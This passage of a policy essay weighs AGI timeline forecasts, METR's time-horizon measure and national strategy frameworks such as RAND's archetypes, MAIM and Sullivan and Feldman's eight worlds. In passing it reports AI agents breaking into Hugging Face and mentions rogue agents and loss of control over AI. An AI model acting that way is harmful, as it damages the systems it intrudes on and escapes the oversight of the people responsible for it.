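| *AI 2027*: superhuman coders in March 2027, superintelligence by the end of that year | April 2025 | Behind schedule, at roughly 65% and later 75% of the predicted pace |
| Redwood Research: METR's trend reaches 16-hour tasks at the end of 2026 | Autumn 2025 | Too slow. A model had reached it by spring. |
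| Marcus: no AGI in Trump's second term | Late 2025 | Open until January 2029 |

Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* is the source for Musk's forecast. Choosing different claims for the table could make either side look better. In this selection, executives' forecasts of when AI would replace human work were too early, while forecasters and critics underestimated how soon it would do well on tests. FRI similarly says that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert on its panel substantially underestimates progress.

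Amodei's forecast about code shows how both errors can occur together. AI now writes most of Anthropic's code, which many people would have found absurd in 2022. But the share of code AI writes doesn't measure how much useful work it does. Redwood noted that in 2025, when AI already wrote a fairly high share of the company's code, employees said it made them only 20 to 40% faster. Amodei was wrong about the date by at least eight months, and the change he predicted mattered less than it sounded.

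Redwood was probably too cautious as well. It expected AI to make engineers at the leading companies perhaps twice as fast by early 2027. METR's November estimate was that Anthropic's overall progress had already roughly doubled in speed, which is harder to achieve than faster engineering.

*AI 2027* has a mixed record. It predicted in April 2025 that superhuman AI coders would exist 23 months later. If progress continued at 65% of the predicted pace, they would arrive after about 35 months, in March 2028. At 75%, they would arrive after about 31 months, in November 2027. The scenario was too fast, but at those rates a government that used it for planning would be wrong about coders by about 8 to 12 months. Someone who dismissed it as a fantasy because of the disappointing autumn of 2025 could turn out to be much further off.

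In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo (2026) moved his forecast earlier again, towards his original dates. In April he brought forward his median for an "automated coder", an AI so useful that an AGI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using it for their work, from late 2029 to mid-2028. His colleague Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. A few months earlier, Marcus had written that even Kokotajlo now agreed with him that AGI probably wouldn't arrive this decade. Kokotajlo's main reason for the revision was METR's measure of task length. His other reasons included the rapid growth in revenue from coding agents.

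### METR's time horizon and its ceiling

To calculate a time horizon, METR runs a model on tasks that take a skilled person different lengths of time, then fits a curve to the successes and failures. In simplified form, the curve is

P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here P is the model's chance of completing a task that takes a person time t, and b describes how steeply P falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon h is the value of t at which P is exactly 50%. A model with a four-hour horizon has a 50% chance of completing a task that takes a person four hours, though the model itself may finish or fail in minutes.

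A 50% success rate is too low for most jobs, so METR also reports an 80% horizon, which is much shorter. On the trend Redwood used, a model that succeeds on 16-hour tasks half the time would succeed 80% of the time only on tasks of three hours or less.

Kokotajlo considers the time horizon the best single piece of evidence for predicting when AI will automate coding. In April he thought an automated coder would need an 80% horizon of about one year of work, or roughly 2,000 hours. Getting there from three hours takes between nine and ten doublings:

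log₂(2,000 / 3) ≈ 9.4

At his latest estimate of four months per doubling, the doublings would take a little over three years. At his earlier estimate of 5.5 months, they would take more than four. He previously required a horizon of three years instead of one, which would add six months at the faster rate. His date of mid-2028 is earlier than this arithmetic suggests because he expects the doublings to speed up as AI helps with research.

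To measure a model's time horizon properly, METR needs plenty of tasks both shorter and longer than that horizon. Claude Mythos Preview could complete most of the tasks in the set, so METR reported only that its horizon was at least 16 hours. Above that level, the estimate depends on a handful of very long tasks. Suppose there were twenty of them, and one model completed 14 while another completed 16. Two equally good models would often differ by that much by chance.

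More long tasks would help, but they are expensive to make because METR has to pay a skilled person to do each one to find out how long it takes. A month-long task costs a month's salary each time. By the time METR has enough of these tasks, they may also be too easy for the leading models.

Because of the ceiling, METR's chart can't show how the newest models rank against each other, or whether the doublings have begun to speed up, as Kokotajlo expects, or have slowed down.

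## National strategies when the date is uncertain

Governments have to pass budgets even though METR's chart can't show how fast the newest models are improving and survey estimates of when AGI will exist differ by decades. Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), who interviewed senior national security leaders for OpenAI, concluded that AI's future was unclear enough to allow "radically different, and often incompatible, visions" of the security landscape. Several analysts have tried to work out which policies suit each possible future, and which would still be worthwhile if the forecast behind them proved wrong.

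### What each belief implies

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, RAND, 2026) sorts expert opinion into three archetypes and splits one of them in two.

| Archetype | Expectation | Date | Policy it implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling maximalists | Larger versions of current models are enough, and AI speeds up the research | AGI in the late 2020s or early 2030s | Invest urgently in safety and prepare for rapid social change |
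| Paradigm shift advocates, nearer end | Scaling helps, but AGI also needs some new methods | AGI in the mid-2030s or 2040s | Build capacity steadily and watch key indicators |
| Paradigm shift advocates, sceptical end | Current methods reach fundamental limits | AGI in the 2050s or later | Govern today's narrower systems, avoid overpreparing and fund varied research |
| Economic sceptics | Capability may advance fast, but adoption is slow | Economic transformation in the 2040s or later | Respond to effects on jobs as they appear |

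Economic sceptics have a view about adoption, so they don't belong on the same scale as the others. An official who expects AGI in 2029 but economic transformation only in 2045 would want urgent safety work and a gradual labour policy. Even a gradual policy needs an early start because, as Sarma and colleagues point out, a government needs years to find the money and build the systems for better unemployment insurance or mass retraining.

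Three language models drafted most of the RAND paper, and the researchers directed, checked and revised it. Ajeya Cotra, Daniel Kokotajlo and Arvind Narayanan gave feedback, so people on both sides had a chance to object to the descriptions. The archetypes summarise opinion and add no evidence about who is right.

Joseph Webster, a fellow at the Atlantic Council think tank in Washington, applies a similar division to the defence budget in *Sprinters, Marathoners & Skeptics on the Future of AI & Power* (2025), written for the national security site War on the Rocks. His sprinters think AGI is imminent and that whichever country gets it first will probably stay ahead for good. If they are right, he thinks America should build data centres and power supplies as fast as it can, hoard advanced chips and hold back China's AGI work. It might have to scrap a new fighter jet or attack submarine to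 pay for this. If AGI then failed to arrive, America would have spent hundreds of billions of dollars while China strengthened its lead in industry.

Marathoners expect AI to spread industry by industry and do not expect AGI by 2030. They care more about running models cheaply than about training the best one, so they want smaller data centres near users, better grids and batteries, and long-term partnerships with countries such as India. Sceptics would fund AI only where it has proved useful and spend the savings on ships and long-range weapons.

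Webster recommends the marathon for now, because a government can speed up or slow down from there. He wrote in August 2025 on the premise that AGI was unlikely in the near term, which the evidence of 2026 weakens. He calls scepticism the riskiest approach because sceptics can do little to hedge except monitor AI. That is unfair to Narayanan and Kapoor, whom he counts as sceptics, since their resilience measures are a hedge. He also probably exaggerates what a sprint would take from the defence budget. American private investment in AI was $109 billion in 2024, while the federal government spent $3.3 billion on AI research in fiscal year 2025. The government could multiply its research spending by ten for about $30 billion more and leave companies to pay for most of the data centres.

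### What would show which archetype is right

Sarma and colleagues suggest watching five things. Scores on reasoning problems unlike the training data help indicate whether current methods are enough for AGI. The share of AI research done by AI helps gauge takeoff speed, and productivity statistics help gauge AI's spread through the economy. If companies spend far more on training runs but get little improvement, returns to scale are running out. Tests of hacking and biological skills show whether models can carry out dangerous operations or only describe them.

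Parts of the RAND researchers' assessment were out of date within months. Early in 2026 they wrote that leading models were well below expert level on FrontierMath and had limited ability to carry out complex operations alone. In July hundreds of AI agents broke into Hugging Face, and by September Epoch AI had declared FrontierMath's hardest tier saturated. By the researchers' own scheme, the mathematics results favour the scaling maximalists on capability, while the modest figures for business adoption still favour the economic sceptics on diffusion.

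The researchers also propose triggers for reconsidering any plan that assumes a late date. One is an AI that can complete multi-week software projects by itself, and another is AI doing more than half of AI research. Suppose "multi-week" means two working weeks, or 80 hours. Claude Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours in the spring of 2026, so a model would need

log₂(80 / 16) ≈ 2.3

doublings, which take about nine months at four months each. A ministry that adopted this trigger at the end of 2026 might see a model reach it early in 2027. It might also miss the event, because METR doesn't yet have enough tasks of that length. The ministry would have to specify a success rate too.

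Sarma and colleagues warn against tying policies to automatic triggers. AI has passed professional exams and scored near the maximum on difficult tests, but no single result changed policy dramatically. They prefer to base each kind of policy on its own evidence. A model that can help design a pathogen is dangerous before anyone sells it, so security rules should respond to what models can do in tests. Labour policy can respond to what happens to jobs, and support for research should continue whatever officials believe about AI timelines.

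### Sullivan and Feldman's eight worlds

In 2022, Jake Sullivan called for "as large of a lead as possible" over China in foundational technologies. After leaving office, he wrote an essay for Foreign Affairs with Tal Feldman, a law student who had built AI systems for the US government. The essay, which Kritik Bakis reposted as *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), describes eight possible worlds, based on two possible answers to each of three questions: whether AI will advance to superintelligence or level off for a long time with uneven abilities, whether it is hard or easy to catch up with a breakthrough, and whether China is racing to the frontier.

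| World | Superintelligence | Catching up | China racing | American priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | Yes | Hard | Yes | Consider a Manhattan Project, tighten chip controls to the limit, seek mutual restraint |
| Two | Yes | Hard | No | Protect the lead, slow down where safety requires it, earn other countries' trust |
| Three | Yes | Easy | Yes | Build resilience, keep pace, work with China to keep AI from terrorists |
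| Four | Yes | Easy | No | Use a short lead to strengthen defences |
| Five | No | Hard | Yes | Fund research for the long term and spread AI early |
| Six | No | Hard | No | Concentrate on safety and shared prosperity |
| Seven | No | Easy | Yes | Finance exports of American AI and release safe models openly |
| Eight | No | Easy | No | Make American systems the world's default |

Sullivan and Feldman think a few priorities make sense in most of these worlds: computing power and the electricity to run it, robotics and advanced manufacturing, basic research, talent, risk management, the spread of American systems abroad, and alliances. They advise officials to choose the world that seems most likely, hedge against the most dangerous ones, such as World One, and know in advance which policies they could reverse.

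A rich country would want most of that list anyway. The framework is more useful for policies that fail in some worlds, such as chip export controls. Sullivan and Feldman would enforce the controls as tightly as possible in World One and still see value in them in World Five. In World Seven the controls do less, and in extreme cases they could even hurt American exports. In World Three their value depends on why catching up is easy. Sullivan and Feldman concede that the controls are essentially useless if China has good chips of its own, but if Chinese companies are copying algorithms or training on American models' output, the controls still delay them.

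The framework leaves out time. Someone who expects superintelligence in 2028 and someone who expects it in 2060 both belong in the first four worlds, though they should spend money very differently. A country could also be in World Eight for five years and then move to World One because somebody discovered a better method. The three answers also affect one another. Sullivan and Feldman expect that if America reached superintelligence first, China would probably start racing at once, which would turn World Two into World One.

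### Three proposals and what they assume about timing

In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, published *Superintelligence Strategy* with Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang. They describe "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, which they compare to nuclear deterrence. If a state seems close to a superintelligence that would let it dominate the others, its rivals can wreck the project. The rivals would start with covert sabotage or open cyberattacks, and bomb the data centre only as a last resort. A state that expects this has little reason to start such a project. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang say they are analysing a standoff that may soon exist, not calling for attacks.

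MAIM depends on governments believing that timelines are short. A government that thinks superintelligence is forty years away won't risk a war over a data centre, and its rivals know that. If the threat is believable, it slows both sides down, which is a large advantage over a race. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) makes this point but also raises the main objection to MAIM, which is that better surveillance and cyber defences may make AI projects very hard to sabotage. Only the threat of missile strikes would then remain, and the standoff would become dangerously unstable. Leopold Aschenbrenner and many others want to guard AI laboratories like weapons sites, which would bring that situation closer. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead of threats of preventive war.

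*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that America make its AI industry harder to disrupt and develop defences against rivals' AI-enabled weapons, so that its leaders never feel they have to act immediately. The strategy tries neither to win the race nor to slow it down. Frelinger and Mueller compared it with nuclear history in a RAND (2026) interview, where Frelinger summed up the idea as "time is an asset". In the 1950s each superpower feared a surprise attack that would destroy its nuclear weapons. By the late 1960s those weapons were much harder to destroy, so a leader in a crisis could wait before acting.

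Their strategy doesn't require a date for AGI. It suits a long, uneven transition best and is weakest if AGI comes very soon. Sarma and colleagues acknowledge that many preparations may not be ready under the shortest credible timelines, and the nuclear change that Frelinger and Mueller take as their model lasted about ten years. Also, if a lead in AGI did last, a country could get through the transition safely and still be permanently dominated.

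CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) sets aside the question of when AGI will arrive. It assumes that AGI is imminent or already exists, and asks how it would change the balance of power between the United States and China. It describes five ways this could happen: faster economic growth, influence over the information people see, new military capabilities, loss of control over AI, and political upheaval. It stresses that AGI creates power only if it does particular valuable jobs more cheaply than the alternatives. A machine that cost tens of thousands of dollars a day to run would replace few human intelligence analysts, however clever it was. This is a good challenge to the race argument's claim that being ahead leads to a decisive strategic advantage.

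CNAS describes four phases, from both countries pursuing AGI to both having it, and admits that the phases may blur if nobody can tell when AGI has arrived. It wants Washington to discuss AGI with Beijing, rehearse when and how it might stop China from building it, and prepare to steal the technology if China gets it first. But a finance minister can't use this approach to decide how much to spend. CNAS advises governments to balance near-term and long-term bets on AI, but the right balance depends on when AGI will arrive, a question its researchers set aside.

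### A worked decision

Many people argue that governments should plan for early AGI because being unprepared would do more harm than preparing too soon. Sarma and colleagues note that this argument can justify almost any amount of spending. Premature rules can also do harm that is easy to overlook, since nobody can count the inventions they prevented. An official can limit the argument by asking how likely a policy must be to prove necessary before its drawbacks are justified.

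Suppose a policy costs 1 unit and saves 5 units if the country turns out to need it. If p is the chance that the country will need it, the policy is worth adopting when 5p > 1, or when p exceeds 20%. An official thinks AI that transforms the economy and security has a 40% chance of arriving within a few years. She assumes that the country will need resilience measures, such as better cyber defences, if that happens and not otherwise. That makes p 40%, twice the threshold, so the measures are easily worth adopting.

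She also considers a sprint, a crash national programme to reach AGI before China. A sprint pays only if AI is near and the winner's lead lasts. If she gives a lasting lead a 30% chance, assuming AI is near, the chance that both are true is

0.40 × 0.30 = 0.12

At 12%, the sprint isn't worth buying.

| AI is near | Lead lasts, if AI is near | Chance the sprint pays | Worth buying |
|---|---|---|---|
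| 40% | 30% | 12% | Resilience |
| 60% | 30% | 18% | Resilience |
| 70% | 30% | 21% | Both |
| 40% | 55% | 22% | Both |
| 15% | 30% | 4.5% | Neither |

Even raising her estimate of the chance that AI is near from 40% to 60% changes neither decision. If she puts the chance of a lasting lead at 30%, she would need to be more than 67% confident that AI is near for the sprint to be worthwhile. If she puts the chance that AI is near at 40%, she would need to think a lasting lead more likely than not. Officials who argue only about dates may therefore be neglecting the more important estimate, the chance of a lasting lead.

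The result also depends on what the lead is for. Ben Buchanan, the former Biden adviser, argues that America should build a lead over China and use it to put safety first, according to GZERO Media's *The high-stakes race to control AI, with Ben Buchanan*. Such a lead needs to last only as long as the safety work takes. If the official thought there was a 60% chance of the lead lasting that long, the total would be 24% and a sprint would be worthwhile. Sullivan and Feldman think a Manhattan Project would probably be unnecessary if China weren't racing, which weakens the case for a sprint. If the official thought China was equally likely to race or not, only half of her 12% would count in favor of a sprint.

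These numbers are invented, and using the same 20% threshold for both policies favours the sprint. If the sprint cost three times as much for the same benefit, its threshold would be 60%. The threshold for resilience would probably be below 20%, because better cyber defences are useful even if AI stops improving.

### How belief in a race can create one

The calculation treats China's behaviour as a fact to estimate, but it depends partly on what America does. Imagine that each country can either race or hold back. If both hold back, each gets 4, and if both race, each gets 1. A country that races alone gets 3, because it wins but takes more risks than it would have liked, and its rival gets 0. If America thinks China will hold back with probability q, holding back is worth 4q to America. Racing is worth

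3q + 1 × (1 − q) = 2q + 1

Holding back is better for a government if q, its estimate of the chance that the other will hold back, is above 50%. Suppose both governments begin at 60% and hold back. A belligerent speech then lowers both estimates to 40%, without changing the technology or anyone's interests. Both governments now race, and each takes the other's programme as proof that it was right to race.

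If racing alone is worth 5 instead of 3, racing is better whatever q is. This is the prisoner's dilemma, to which RAND has compared the AGI race. Reassuring speeches would then achieve nothing, and the two governments would need an agreement they could check and enforce. Which game they are in depends largely on whether a lone winner could control AGI and keep its lead. Aschenbrenner would put the value of racing alone above 4, while Max Tegmark would put it very low because he thinks the winner would lose control like everyone else. Threats of sabotage are meant to turn the prisoner's dilemma into the first game by reducing the reward for racing alone.

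Sarma and colleagues describe a milder case in the chip industry. Gordon Moore's observation about how fast chips were improving became a target that companies planned around, and he later called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". Optimistic forecasts of AGI can likewise attract money and talent that bring it closer, while pessimistic ones can reduce investment. But belief can't make a method work, and the Strategic Computing Initiative of the 1980s failed despite the fear of Japan behind it.

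China's restrictions on buying American chips suggest that both countries could still hold back. A calmer White House wouldn't end the competition, because American companies are racing one another anyway, but it could avoid giving Beijing a reason to start a state programme. Some of CNAS's recommendations risk giving Beijing that reason, because a leaked exercise on stopping China's AGI work would look there like preparation for an attack.

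### What both views support, and where they conflict

The White House committee of 2016 thought that believers and sceptics should want almost the same policies, and that is still true of many measures. Government experts who can test models are useful to an official who wants early warning of superintelligence and to one who wants to know whether a hospital's new software works. Better cyber defences protect against rogue agents and ordinary criminals, and a channel to Beijing for reporting AI incidents helps whether a rogue agent or a criminal is responsible. RAND also argues that if harmful AI incidents become common, a country that handles them well could gain an advantage over its rivals, which gives people who care mainly about competition a reason to pay for resilience.

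Webster's three camps sometimes agree on a goal but disagree on the details. All three need electricity, but sprinters want it now for giant training campuses, marathoners want much of it near the businesses that use AI, and sceptics worry about building too much. Sprinters and marathoners both want foreign talent, but sprinters would immediately give visas to a few elite researchers, while marathoners would spend years building links with universities abroad.

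On other questions the two views conflict. Someone who expects AGI soon has good reason to deny China chips and keep the best models secret, while someone who expects slow diffusion may prefer to sell the chips and publish safe models so that other countries build on American technology. They also disagree about whether to merge the leading laboratories and whether to give up conventional weapons to pay for AI.

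A government that hasn't decided between the two views can at least consider which mistakes it could undo. It can lift an export ban in a day, but it can't recall chips that it has let companies sell, or model weights that people have already downloaded. This is a reason for caution about allowing chip sales and the release of weights. The reason is weaker for chips, because a long ban also encourages China to build its own chip factories, which would keep running after the US lifted the ban.
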